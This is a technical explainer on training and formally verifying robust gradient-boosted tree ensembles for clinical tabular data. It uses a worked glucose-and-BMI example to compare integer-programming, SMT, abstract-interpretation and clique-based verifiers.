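# Robust boosted tree ensembles for medical tabular data: training, formal verification and the cost in accuracy

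## Boosted trees, small changes to a patient's record, and what a proof of robustness says

Gradient-boosted decision trees are machine-learning models that predict an outcome from tabular data. In medicine, each row is usually a patient, and each column is a laboratory value, a vital sign or an item of history. The best-known implementations are XGBoost and LightGBM, two free software libraries. These models compare measurements with fixed cut-offs, so their output changes in jumps. A glucose reading one unit higher can cross a cut-off and change the prediction from "no diabetes" to "diabetes".

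Robustness verification means proving, for a particular patient, that no error up to a stated size can flip the model's prediction. Robust training means building the model so that more of these proofs succeed. Both grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model fail. The same mathematics applies to accidental errors. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, cite both worst-case measurement error and malicious changes as reasons to want robust models.

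### From one tree to a boosted ensemble

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests. Each node compares one feature (one column of the table) with a threshold, and sends the record left if the value is at or below the threshold and right if it is above. The record eventually reaches a leaf, which holds a number. The usual learning algorithm, described by Blockeel, Devos and colleagues (2023) in *Decision trees*, picks the test that is most informative about the outcome, splits the training records by its result, and repeats this within each part until the parts are too small to split reliably. A tree with a single split is called a stump.

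Every test on the way to a leaf confines one feature to an interval. The records that reach a given leaf therefore fill a box, with one interval per feature, and a feature that is not tested on the path can take any value. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, by Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, gives a small example with two features. The root tests whether x₁ ≤ 10. Records that pass go on to the test x₂ ≤ 5, and the rest go to the test x₂ ≤ 8. This gives four leaves, whose boxes cover the plane without overlapping. One leaf has the score 0.8 and the box x₁ ≤ 10, x₂ > 5, which contains the record (8, 6), so the tree gives that record 0.8.

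Boosting adds many such trees together. The total score of a record x is

F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_T(x),

and the sign of F(x) gives the class. The training algorithm builds the sum one tree at a time and never revises the earlier ones. Write y = +1 for patients with the disease and y = −1 for those without, so that y·F(x) is positive when the model is right. With the exponential loss that Andriushchenko and Hein use, the next tree is fitted to the same records with weights exp(−y·F(x)). A record that the current sum gets right by 1.4 has weight 0.25, while one that it gets wrong by 0.5 has weight 1.65, so the new tree mostly repairs existing mistakes. XGBoost and LightGBM normally use the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y·F(x))), for two-class problems, to much the same effect.

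(In practice the software converts the sum into a probability and compares that with a cut-off, which for a rare outcome may be far from one half. The conversion is strictly increasing, so any cut-off on the probability is also a cut-off on the sum. Subtracting a constant brings it back to zero.)

Each tree's output is constant inside each of its boxes, so the sum is constant wherever one box from every tree overlaps. There are only finitely many of these overlaps. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) contrasts this with neural networks, whose decision boundaries are continuous. A patient's glucose can change in infinitely many ways, but a boosted ensemble can produce only finitely many scores, and a proof only has to account for those scores.

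### Boosted trees on clinical tables

*Early prediction of in-hospital deterioration after emergency department admission* (Cheng, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical use of boosted trees. The researchers took the records of 169,807 patients admitted from the emergency department to ordinary wards at two Taiwanese medical centres, and trained XGBoost to predict cardiac arrest, mechanical ventilation or transfer to intensive care within 48 hours. They measured performance by AUC (or AUROC), the chance that the model ranks a random patient who deteriorates above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is guessing. The model's AUC was 0.87, and 0.82 at a third hospital with 54,515 patients. The National Early Warning Score, a points system based on vital signs, had AUCs of 0.71 and 0.67.

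The strongest predictor in that model was the respiratory rate just before the patient left for the ward. Its standard deviation across the training patients was 2.7 breaths a minute, so a miscount of two or three breaths shifts the recorded rate by about one standard deviation. The AUC does not measure how much such an error changes an individual prediction.

Boosted trees are popular for medical tabular data partly because they train fast, need little tuning and run on ordinary processors. Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026), in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, add that the tools for tracing a prediction back to its features are mature. Until recently, boosted trees were also the safe choice for accuracy. Yıldız and Kalayci (2024), in *Gradient Boosting Decision Trees on Medical Diagnosis over Tabular Data*, found that these models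 ranked best on average across seven medical datasets, ahead of logistic regression, support vector machines and several deep networks built for tables.

That comparison left out tabular foundation models, which are now the main competition. A developer trains these transformer networks once on a very large number of tables, often synthetic ones. The user supplies labelled patient records together with the new patient's record, and the network returns a prediction without further training. The best-known family is TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs.

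Foundation models now lead on general-purpose benchmarks. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that every method in the top ten of TabArena, the standard leaderboard, is either a foundation model or an automated system that tunes and combines many models. Prior Labs is describing its own product, but the ranking also covers competitors' models. Foundation models have been weaker on large tables and "grouped" data, where the test records come from a group absent in training, such as a new hospital. *Beyond IID* (2026) found that tuned traditional methods still beat the open foundation models there. Prior Labs has since narrowed that gap, but concedes that tuned conventional neural networks still lead on grouped, time-ordered and large datasets.

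The results are much closer on medical data. Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues (2026), in *TabBioMed*, ran 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets. At least one foundation model reached the top five on 88 of the datasets, and at least one tree-based model did so on 57. Yet the ten models with the best average ranks, which include LightGBM and a third boosted-tree library, CatBoost, did not differ significantly from one another. XGBoost ranked eleventh. LightGBM took a median of 0.02 seconds to score a thousand records, and TabPFN-2.5 took about 71 seconds.

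Shaktah and colleagues compared TabPFN-2.5 with twelve established models on twelve clinical tasks. It scored higher than the best established model on two tasks and lower on ten, with most gaps within 0.02 AUC. The comparison slightly disadvantages TabPFN because the best model was chosen separately for each task, based on its score there. *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* placed both TabPFN and boosted trees, especially CatBoost, in the top tier across eight hospital datasets.

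Boosted trees have the advantage on intensive-care data. *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability* (2025) found that no neural or foundation model consistently beat XGBoost on eICU, a large intensive-care database. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) measured an AUC on eICU of 0.792 for tuned XGBoost and 0.771 for TabFM, the strongest foundation model in their study. On MIMIC-III, another intensive-care database, the figures were 0.819 and 0.811. But they gave the foundation models at most 3,000 training rows and XGBoost roughly 18,000 to 20,000, so some of XGBoost's lead must come from the extra data. On a diabetes dataset of 768 patients, where the cap makes no difference, TabFM led by 0.844 to 0.828, a gap smaller than XGBoost's variation from one random split to the next.

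None of these clinical comparisons includes TabPFN-3.5, which may do better. So far, a hospital that picks boosted trees loses little accuracy, perhaps a point or two of AUC on a small table. Switching to foundation models would not remove the problem of small changes. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani (2025) reduced the accuracy of TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL, by slightly altering the test records in benchmarks that included one from healthcare. Foundation models also lack the finite list of scores that makes proofs about trees feasible.

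### How much may a record change?

A proof of robustness must precisely define the changes it covers. Let x be the recorded values, x′ the altered ones, and δ = x′ − x the change. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ, and there are three common ways to measure that size.

- The L∞ budget limits the largest change to any single feature: max |δᵢ| ≤ ε. Every feature may move at once, each by up to ε.
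- The L1 budget limits the total: |δ₁| + … + |δ_d| ≤ ε. Whatever one feature uses up is gone for the others.
- The L0 budget limits how many features change, and puts no limit on how far they go.

For the first two, the units matter a great deal. A single ε for glucose in mg/dL and for body mass index (BMI) in kg/m² makes no sense until somebody has put them on a common scale. Andriushchenko and Hein rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1. If glucose spans 50 to 200 mg/dL in the data, ε = 0.05 then means 7.5 mg/dL. One can also divide each feature by the error one thinks plausible for it, after which ε = 1 means "everything may be off by its own plausible error". (What is plausible for a real clinical record is a separate and harder matter.)

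The ensemble F is robust at x, for a given norm and ε, if F(x′) has the same sign as F(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x.

### A patient with a glucose of 124

Take an ensemble of three stumps, in which a positive total means diabetes.

- Tree 1 gives +0.6 if glucose exceeds 126 mg/dL, and −0.6 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives +0.5 if glucose is at most 121 mg/dL, and −0.5 otherwise.
- Tree 3 gives +0.3 if BMI exceeds 30, and −0.3 otherwise.

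(Tree 2 is medically backwards. It is there because it pulls against Tree 1, and conflicts of that sort are what separate good verification methods from crude ones.)

The patient does not have diabetes, and has a glucose of 124 and a BMI of 25. The score is −0.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −1.4, so the model correctly predicts no diabetes. We allow glucose to change by up to 5 mg/dL and BMI by up to 1, which is an L∞ budget of ε = 1 once glucose is divided by 5. BMI stays between 24 and 26, below the threshold of 30, so Tree 3 always gives −0.3. Glucose ranges from 119 to 129, and the thresholds at 121 and 126 split that range into three intervals.

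| Glucose (mg/dL) | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 119 to 121 | −0.6 | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| above 121, up to 126 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| above 126, up to 129 | +0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

The highest total is −0.2, which is still negative. The patient is robust, and those three rows are the whole proof.

A simpler method finds each tree's worst reachable leaf separately and adds up the values. Tree 1 can reach +0.6, Tree 2 can reach +0.5, and Tree 3 can reach only −0.3, so the sum is +0.8. This sum is the tree-wise bound, and it proves nothing here, because a positive bound doesn't show whether the prediction can flip. The +0.6 leaf needs glucose above 126, while the +0.5 leaf needs it at or below 121. Each leaf's box is within the patient's reach, but the boxes do not overlap, so no single glucose value falls in both.

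For the same patient, robustness also depends on the norm. Under an L0 budget of 1, either value, but not both, may be wrong by any amount. Changing glucose alone never lifts the total above −0.2, and changing BMI alone never lifts it above −0.8, so the prediction holds. It fails under an L0 budget of 2, because a glucose of 130 with a BMI of 31 scores +0.4. With glucose still divided by 5, any flip needs BMI to rise by more than 5, so the prediction holds for every L∞ budget up to 5. An L1 budget must also cover the glucose shift of just over 2 mg/dL (0.4 of a unit), so the prediction holds up to 5.4.

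### Verifiers and error rates

A verifier is a program for determining whether changes within a given budget can flip an ensemble's prediction for a record. It is sound if it never certifies a vulnerable record as robust, and exact if it also certifies every robust record. The tree-wise bound is sound because the true worst total can never exceed the sum of the separate worst cases, but it is not exact, as the patient above shows. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, treat inexact verifiers as ones that may return "unknown".

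The interval check is exact only because the example is so simple. Each stump uses one feature, and an L∞ budget lets each feature change independently of the others, so one can find the worst glucose and the worst BMI separately and add the results. Deeper trees combine features along a path, and for them the exact problem is NP-hard. An attack instead searches for a change that flips the prediction. Finding one proves that the record is vulnerable, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is robust, because the attack may have missed such a change.

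These answers can be summarized over a test set as three error rates. Test error is the share of unaltered records that the model misclassifies. Robust test error is the share that it misclassifies either unaltered or after some change within the budget. Certified error is the share for which the verifier could not prove that the prediction is correct and stable, and it is a proven upper bound on the robust test error. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 test patients wrong, an attack flips 7 more, and a sound verifier proves 65 of the rest stable. Then the test error is 20%, the certified error is 35%, and the robust test error is between 27% and 35%. An exact verifier would settle the remaining 8 patients and so determine the robust test error. Without one, we can't tell from a high certified error alone whether the model is fragile or the verifier is merely weak.

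A certificate for one patient does not apply to another. With the same ensemble and budget, a second patient who also has a glucose of 124, but a BMI of 31 instead of 25, scores −0.8, well below zero. The score becomes +0.4 if glucose rises to 127 and +0.2 if it falls to 120, so either change reverses its sign.

A certificate does not show that the prediction is correct. If the first patient did have diabetes, the three rows of the table would not change, and they would prove that the model misses the diagnosis at every glucose value from 119 to 129. Papers differ on whether the definition of "robust" should include correctness. Calzavara and colleagues call a record robust only if the prediction is both stable and correct, which is sensible on a test set, where the true labels are known. For a patient on a ward, nobody knows the label yet, so a verifier can prove only that the prediction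 is stable.

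## Exact proofs for a trained ensemble with integer programming and logic solvers

The proof for the patient with a glucose of 124 took a table of three rows, one for each way the stumps' leaves can overlap within the budget. A clinical model may have hundreds of trees with dozens of leaves each, so its table would be too long to write out. Exact verifiers reach the same answer without the full table. Some use a general-purpose solver, and others split the patient's range only as finely as the proof requires.

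### Why many trees are harder than one

Exact verification of a single tree is easy, and the work grows linearly with the number of leaves. The verifier goes through the leaves, finds those the altered record can reach, and checks the signs of their scores.

With several trees, the chosen leaves must also overlap one another. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) point out in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* that B trees of depth d have up to 2^(dB) combinations of leaves. For 20 trees of depth 5, that is 2^100, or about 10^30. Many combinations are impossible because they require, for example, a glucose both at most 121 and above 126, but finding a possible one with a positive total is still not easy.

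Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, showed that the search is NP-complete, even with no limit on how far the record may change. A proposed record is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also quickly solve a large family of other problems with no known fast method.

Their proof turns a problem from that family, 3-SAT, into a tree ensemble. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no variables can be assigned values so that every clause on a list holds, such as "A or not B or C". Each clause becomes a tree that tests its three variables in turn. The clause is false on only one path through the tree (here A is no, B is yes and C is no). The leaf on that path scores −m, where m is the number of clauses, and every other leaf scores +1. An assignment that satisfies every clause therefore totals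 +m, while one that breaks any clause totals at most −m + (m − 1) = −1. So the ensemble can give a positive total exactly when all the clauses can hold together.

This construction needs one tree per clause, so the difficulty comes from the number of trees. For any fixed number of trees, one can try every combination of leaves in polynomial time. Depth matters too, since stumps are easy under an L∞ budget. (Two levels are already enough to make the problem hard. If each tree scores 1 when a two-variable clause holds and 0 otherwise, the ensemble counts satisfied clauses, and deciding whether that count can reach a given number is also NP-complete.)

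NP-completeness describes the worst case, so the problem could still be easy in practice for ensembles produced by ordinary training. Kantchelian and colleagues built an exact method to find out.

### The integer program

Their method finds the nearest record that the ensemble puts in the other class. The distance to that record determines whether the prediction holds at any given budget. If the record is 5 units away, the prediction holds for every smaller change. They express the search as a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a linear expression subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers.

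Each distinct threshold gets a binary variable, equal to 1 if the value is at or below the threshold and 0 otherwise. The worked ensemble needs three: p₁₂₁ and p₁₂₆ for glucose, and q₃₀ for BMI. The unaltered patient has p₁₂₁ = 0, p₁₂₆ = 1 and q₃₀ = 1. Each leaf also gets a binary variable, equal to 1 if the record lands in that leaf. These are ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ for Tree 1, ℓ₃ and ℓ₄ for Tree 2, and ℓ₅ and ℓ₆ for Tree 3, with the "at or below" leaf first. The program minimises b subject to the following constraints.

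- Ordering: p₁₂₁ ≤ p₁₂₆
- Tree 1: ℓ₁ = p₁₂₆ and ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ = 1
- Tree 2: ℓ₃ = p₁₂₁ and ℓ₃ + ℓ₄ = 1
- Tree 3: ℓ₅ = q₃₀ and ℓ₅ + ℓ₆ = 1
- Flipped prediction: −0.6ℓ₁ + 0.6ℓ₂ + 0.5ℓ₃ − 0.5ℓ₄ − 0.3ℓ₅ + 0.3ℓ₆ ≥ 0
- Glucose distance: 0.4 − 0.4p₁₂₆ + 0.6p₁₂₁ ≤ b
- BMI distance: 5 − 5q₃₀ ≤ b

The ordering constraint ensures that a glucose value of at most 121 also counts as at most 126. The glucose distance is 0 if the value stays between the two thresholds, 0.4 if it rises just past 126 (a change of 2 mg/dL, in units of 5 mg/dL) and 0.6 if it falls to 121.

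Replacing the leaf variables by the threshold variables turns the total score into

0.4 + p₁₂₁ − 1.2p₁₂₆ − 0.6q₃₀.

With a budget of ε = 1, BMI cannot pass 30, so q₃₀ = 1 and the total is −0.2 + p₁₂₁ − 1.2p₁₂₆. Setting p₁₂₁ = 1 and p₁₂₆ = 0 would give +0.8, the tree-wise bound from the previous section, but the ordering constraint p₁₂₁ ≤ p₁₂₆ forbids this. The constraint also limits the total to at most −0.2 − 0.2p₁₂₆, which proves without the table that the total never exceeds −0.2.

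Solvers construct these proofs by branch and bound. They first let the binary variables take fractional values, which makes the program easy to solve and gives an optimistic answer. If even that answer rules out a flip, the search ends. Otherwise the solver fixes one variable at 0 and then at 1, and repeats the process for each case. A single bound can eliminate very many leaf combinations, but in the worst case the solver keeps splitting until few remain to eliminate. It doesn't need to branch on the leaf variables, because the thresholds determine them.

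If the budget b is minimised rather than fixed, the solver has to set q₃₀ = 0 to make the total positive, and it returns b = 5. Minimising the sum of the two distances gives 5.4, and minimising the number of changed features gives 2. The same constraints therefore work for L∞, L1 and L0 budgets.

Deeper trees change only the constraints that link leaves to thresholds. Take the two-level tree from the previous section, whose root tests x₁ ≤ 10 and whose left branch then tests x₂ ≤ 5. At the root, the leaf variables on the left add up to the root's threshold variable. The same equation would be wrong for x₂ ≤ 5, because a record with x₁ above 10 never reaches that test. An active leaf below that test still forces the threshold variable to match the leaf's path, but the threshold variable does not force any leaf to be active. The program grows in proportion to the size of the ensemble. It can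 also exclude records that no patient could have. For example, if a table codes blood group as several yes-or-no columns, one more equation requires exactly one of them to be "yes".

Kantchelian and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 4 to tell 2s from 6s, with a test error of 0.25%. Using the commercial solver Gurobi, they found the smallest change that flipped the prediction for each of 100 correctly classified images, under every distance they considered. So the problem can be solved for an ensemble of realistic size, even though it is NP-complete. Boosted trees and random forests were easier to fool than the linear models, neural networks and support vector machine in the same comparison.

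The solver failed on a second ensemble, which had 1,000 trees of depth 6 and which they had trained partly on altered images to make it more robust. The search was still running after a day on a six-core machine, so they used the best flip the solver could find in an hour. Like any attack, this does not certify robustness.

### The same question as a logical formula

VeriGB, a tool from Nokia Bell Labs, puts the question to an SMT solver instead. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories". Such a solver takes a formula that mixes logic with arithmetic and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, build the formula from the leaves up. A leaf becomes the tests on its path joined by "and", together with its score. A tree becomes its leaves joined by "or". Writing g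 for glucose, m for BMI and w₁, w₂ and w₃ for the trees' scores, the worked example is:

- (g ≤ 126 and w₁ = −0.6) or (g > 126 and w₁ = 0.6)
- (g ≤ 121 and w₂ = 0.5) or (g > 121 and w₂ = −0.5)
- (m ≤ 30 and w₃ = −0.3) or (m > 30 and w₃ = 0.3)
- 119 ≤ g ≤ 129 and 24 ≤ m ≤ 26
- w₁ + w₂ + w₃ > 0

Any values of g and m that satisfied all five lines at once would give an altered record that flips the prediction. No such values exist, so the prediction for this patient is robust. The formula needs no ordering constraint because the solver's arithmetic already accounts for 121 being less than 126.

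VeriGB shortens the formula by removing leaves that no change within the budget can reach, such as the one for BMI above 30. It also restricts whole-number features, like age in years, to whole-number changes. With many classes, it runs a separate search for each class that might overtake the predicted one. A yes-or-no diagnosis has only one alternative class, so splitting the search this way doesn't speed it up.

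Einziger and colleagues describe VeriGB as the first tool to verify gradient-boosted models. This overstates its novelty, since an optimal distance from the integer program already proves robustness for every smaller budget. Their experiments show that tree depth affects how many inputs can be proved robust. Among MNIST models with about 96% accuracy, VeriGB proved 53% of images robust to a change of one brightness level (out of 255) for 100 trees of depth 4, but only 27.5% for 18 trees of depth 20. Unfinished runs accounted for almost none of the difference.

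In larger models, unfinished runs distort the percentages. For 50 trees of depth 8, VeriGB verified 40% of images against changes of three levels and 42.5% against changes of five. Any image that is robust to changes of five levels is also robust to changes of three, so the increase must come from differences in which searches finished within the ten-minute limit.

### Splitting the patient's range into boxes

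Silva and VoTE are purpose-built verifiers that need no general solver. Both use abstract interpretation, a software analysis technique that covers a whole set of inputs in one calculation. *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) explains Silva's procedure.

Silva starts with the box of all records within the budget, which here covers glucose from 119 to 129 and BMI from 24 to 26. It finds the leaves that the box can reach in each tree, then adds up the lowest scores and the highest scores across the trees. The total lies between −1.4 and +0.8, which is inconclusive because it could have either sign. Silva then splits the box along one tree's leaves and bounds each piece again. Tree 1 splits glucose at 126. Above 126, every tree has only one reachable leaf and the total is −0.2. At or below 126, Tree 1 contributes −0.6, Tree 2 at most +0.5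 and Tree 3 −0.3, so the total is at most −0.4. The total is negative in both pieces, which completes the proof without a split at 121.

If a piece remains inconclusive, Silva splits it along the leaves of another tree. Once Silva has used every tree, each piece corresponds to one leaf per tree and has an exact score, so the method always reaches an answer if time and memory allow. When it finds a piece that the ensemble puts in another class, it outputs the whole piece, which is a box of altered records.

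The first version of VoTE, published by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, enumerated every possible combination of overlapping leaves. This worked for a vehicle-collision problem with six features, but on MNIST, with no budget to limit the range, it had not finished after 72 hours for even five trees of depth 10. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles* then added the bounds. VoTE now labels each box "pass", "fail" or "unsure" and splits only the unsure ones. For 25 boosted trees of depth 15 on the collision data, this cut the time for 3,000 test records from 576 seconds to 5.

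### What size of model they can handle

The table lists some of the largest boosted models in these papers. The hardware, budgets and time limits differ, so the table shows what each group achieved but does not rank the tools.

| Tool | Data | Trees × depth | Records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer program, Kantchelian and colleagues | MNIST, 2s and 6s (784 features) | 1,000 × 4 | 100 | All solved |
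| VeriGB, Einziger and colleagues | House prices (19 features) | 500 × 3 to 10 | 200 | 16% unfinished after 10 minutes |
| VeriGB, Einziger and colleagues | MNIST, all digits | 100 × 10 | 200 | 60% unfinished after 10 minutes |
| Silva, Ranzato and Zanella | MNIST, all digits | 150 × 10 | 10,000 | 2.6 hours, under 1% unfinished |
| Silva, Ranzato and Zanella | Electric-drive signals (48 features) | 30 × 7 | 10,000 | 6.9 hours |
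| VoTE, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani | MNIST, all digits | 50 × 10 | 10,500 | 6.5 hours |

None of these papers used clinical data. The electric-drive table is probably the closest match to it, with 48 numerical features, each allowed to change by up to 1% of its range. On that table, at depth 6, Silva took 9 seconds for 15 trees, 109 for 20, 836 for 25 and 6,186 for 30, so every five extra trees multiplied the time by at least seven. At that rate, verifying an XGBoost model with a few hundred trees would be infeasible. Yet Silva handled 150 deeper trees on MNIST, which has far more features, probably because a change of one brightness level crosses few thresholds, while a 1% change in a continuous signal can cross many.

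These figures look better for checking one patient at a time. With 30 trees of depth 6, Silva took 0.6 seconds per record on average and 94 seconds for the slowest. A hospital can also shrink the problem by allowing changes only in the values it distrusts. The house-price test worked with up to 500 trees partly because Einziger and colleagues let only six floor and land areas vary.

Training for robustness can make matters worse, as it did for the integer program. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani saw the same with VoTE's first version: when they added noisy copies of the training records, verifying 25 boosted trees of depth 15 took 1,642 seconds instead of 511. (Training can also have the opposite effect, if it keeps the thresholds on each feature far enough apart.)

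Faster methods have since overtaken all four tools, mainly clique-based verification, which works directly on overlapping leaf boxes, and Veritas, a guided search that can stop early with a bound. Solver-based work has continued, though. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, 2025) again uses linear constraints on binary variables, for the related question of how sensitive an ensemble is to particular features, and reports better performance than existing approaches.

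VoTE's developers have since worked on explanations, which are sets of recorded values meant to guarantee the prediction whatever the other values are. Checking that an explanation is correct therefore means proving that the prediction is robust when the other values can change without limit. Törnblom, Karlsson and Nadjm-Tehrani (2023) describe a checker that does this several orders of magnitude faster than the alternatives. For the patient above, "BMI is 25" is a correct explanation of "no diabetes", because no change in glucose alone can make the total positive.

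### Errors in verifiers

If a verifier reports a flip, anyone can check it by running the model on the altered record. A verdict of "robust" can't be checked this way, and a bug that makes the verifier skip part of the patient's range produces the same output as a genuine proof.

Ranzato and Zanella ran VoTE and Silva on MNIST, using separately trained models of the same size. The shares of robust images differed by up to 3.6 percentage points, which Ranzato and Zanella could not explain. There is a much larger discrepancy between their results and VoTE's own paper. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had found 16.0% of images robust for 50 boosted trees of depth 10, after 6.5 hours. Ranzato and Zanella ran VoTE on a boosted model of the same size, with almost the same accuracy and the same budget, and found 92.4% robust in five seconds. VoTE's robustness figures for random forests agree to the decimal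 in the two papers. The discrepancy for boosted trees may come from different training settings or a bug.

Linköping University's *Formal Verification of Machine Learning Models* (2020) summarises a project in which Törnblom later compared the two tools. Differences in the robustness they measured led to the discovery of errors in both. Ranzato and Zanella had proved that Silva's algorithm is exact, but their proof did not cover its implementation.

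Silva and VoTE use nearly the same method, so they could share a mistake that comparing them wouldn't expose. An integer program would be a more independent check. The verifier could also output its proof, which for our patient consists of two boxes and a bound for each. A short separate program could then confirm that the boxes cover the whole range and that the bounds are right, and this program would be far easier to inspect than a full solver.

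Even a correctly coded verifier can prove a result about a model slightly different from the one that was trained. Ensembles add their scores in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, so the total can depend on the precision and order of the operations. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani therefore made VoTE use the same 32-bit numbers and the same order as the libraries that trained the models. VeriGB's formulas use exact fractions and so describe an ensemble that never rounds. The integer program is also imprecise. BMI must go above 30 to flip the prediction, and Kantchelian and colleagues represent "above" by a margin of 0.0001, about the size of the solver's numerical tolerance. These differences don't matter when the worst total is −0.2, but they could matter for a patient whose worst total is within rounding error of zero. A conservative verifier would not certify such a patient.

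With three or more classes, a verifier can also give wrong answers if it uses the usual shortcut of comparing classes two at a time. Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024) proved in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* that this shortcut can fail when checking whether a change can produce one particular class. In their example, one record gives classes 0, 1 and 2 totals of 15, 6 and 18, and another gives them 16, 20 and 8. Class 0 beats class 1 in the first record and class 2 in the second, so both pairwise searches succeed, but no record exists for which class 0 beats both. On benchmark datasets, they found that the shortcut gave wrong answers 7% to 30% of the time. The problem does not arise when checking whether the prediction can change to any other class, because one class overtaking the predicted one is enough. With only two classes, the two checks are the same.

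## Faster proofs from overlapping leaf regions and bounded search

Proving that a prediction is stable rarely requires the exact worst total. For the patient with a glucose of 124, any upper bound below zero is enough. The tree-wise bound of +0.8 is too loose, and a large model has too many leaf combinations to list. In 2019 Chen and colleagues published a method that starts from the tree-wise bound and tightens it for as long as the user allows. Veritas, a verifier from KU Leuven, later improved on this method by first examining the combinations that could give the worst totals.

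### Leaves as nodes in a graph

For a single tree, Chen and colleagues calculate the exact distance to the nearest input that flips the prediction. For each leaf of the opposite class, they measure how far each feature must move to enter the leaf's box, which is zero if the value is already inside the box's interval. The largest of these gaps is the L∞ distance to the leaf. Suppose a two-level tree has such a leaf for glucose above 126 and BMI above 30. Our patient is 0.4 units below the glucose threshold and 5 units below the BMI threshold, so the leaf is at distance 5. The smallest distance to any leaf of the opposite class is the budget at which the tree's prediction flips, and one pass through the tree finds it.

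For an ensemble, they build a graph. Its nodes are the leaves that the altered record can reach, and each node's weight is the leaf's score. An edge joins two leaves of different trees if their boxes overlap. The patient's graph has five nodes, because the budget rules out a BMI above 30:

- Tree 1: glucose ≤ 126 (−0.6) and glucose > 126 (+0.6)
- Tree 2: glucose ≤ 121 (+0.5) and glucose > 121 (−0.5)
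- Tree 3: BMI ≤ 30 (−0.3)

The BMI leaf has an edge to each of the four glucose leaves, since it doesn't restrict glucose. Between Trees 1 and 2, the only missing edge is the one from "glucose > 126" to "glucose ≤ 121".

A clique is a set of nodes that all have edges to one another. If a clique contains one leaf from every tree, some record within the budget reaches all those leaves, and the clique's total weight is the ensemble's score for that record. The worst case is the clique of this kind with the highest total weight. Our patient's graph has three such cliques, with weights −0.4, −1.4 and −0.2, which match the rows of the original table.

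Checking pairs of leaves is enough because boxes that all overlap in pairs share a common point, which isn't always true of other shapes, such as circles. On a single feature, each box is an interval. The interval with the highest lower end overlaps all the others, and they start no higher, so a value just above that lower end lies in every interval. The same is true for each feature, and combining these values gives a record that lies in every box. Under an L∞ budget the allowed records also form a box, so if that box overlaps each leaf's box, at least one record within the budget lies in all of them.

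Finding the heaviest clique is still hard. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, Chen and colleagues show that the time grows no faster than the smaller of n^K and (2Kn)^d. With a fixed number of features, (2Kn)^d is polynomial, but it can still be very large. One of their test models predicts diabetes from 8 features with 20 trees of depth 5, so each tree has up to 32 leaves. For that model, n^K is about 10^30 and (2Kn)^d is about 7 × 10^24.

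### Merging trees in groups

Chen and colleagues merge the trees in small groups instead of listing every clique. Within a group, they find every overlapping combination of leaves and replace it with a single node. The node's box is the region the leaves share, and its weight is the sum of their scores. The group then acts like one larger tree. Adding up the highest weight in each group gives a bound on the total that no longer counts impossible combinations within a group.

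Merging Trees 1 and 2 gives three nodes for our patient:

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Tree 1 + Tree 2 |
|---|---|
| 119 to 121 | −0.1 |
| above 121, up to 126 | −1.1 |
| above 126, up to 129 | +0.1 |

The highest weight is +0.1, and Tree 3 adds −0.3. The bound drops from +0.8 to −0.2, which is the exact worst total and proves that the patient is robust.

The bound depends on which trees are merged first. Merging Trees 2 and 3 instead would give weights of +0.2 and −0.8. Adding Tree 1's +0.6 to the higher weight gives +0.8 again, because this merge doesn't account for the conflict between Trees 1 and 2. The algorithm groups trees by their order in the ensemble, which may not put conflicting trees together. Further rounds merge the groups themselves, and once a single group is left, every conflict has been accounted for and the bound is exact. But each round can multiply the number of nodes, so on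 a large model the user has to stop after a few rounds.

A faster refinement uses only the edges between neighbouring groups. It picks one node per group to maximise the total, and requires each node to overlap the next. On our example it gives a bound of −0.2 without merging, as long as Trees 1 and 2 are next to each other. If Tree 3 sat between them, its BMI leaf would overlap both conflicting glucose leaves and the bound would go back to +0.8.

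Each run tests one budget, and a ten-step binary search finds the largest budget the method can certify. The starting box doesn't have to be symmetric or equally wide for every feature. A hospital could let glucose vary by 5 mg/dL in either direction, allow a self-reported weight to be too low but not too high, and hold age fixed.

### How fast and how tight merging is

Chen and colleagues compared merging with the integer program on XGBoost models for nine datasets. The table shows five of their ordinarily trained models. Distances are averages over test records, with each feature scaled from 0 to 1, and times are per record.

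| Data | Trees × depth | Exact distance | Certified by merging | Integer program | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 × 6 | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
| Diabetes | 20 × 5 | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.061 s | 0.018 s |
| MNIST, 2s and 6s | 1,000 × 4 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 23 s | 0.59 s |
| Web spam | 100 × 8 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 47 s | 0.40 s |
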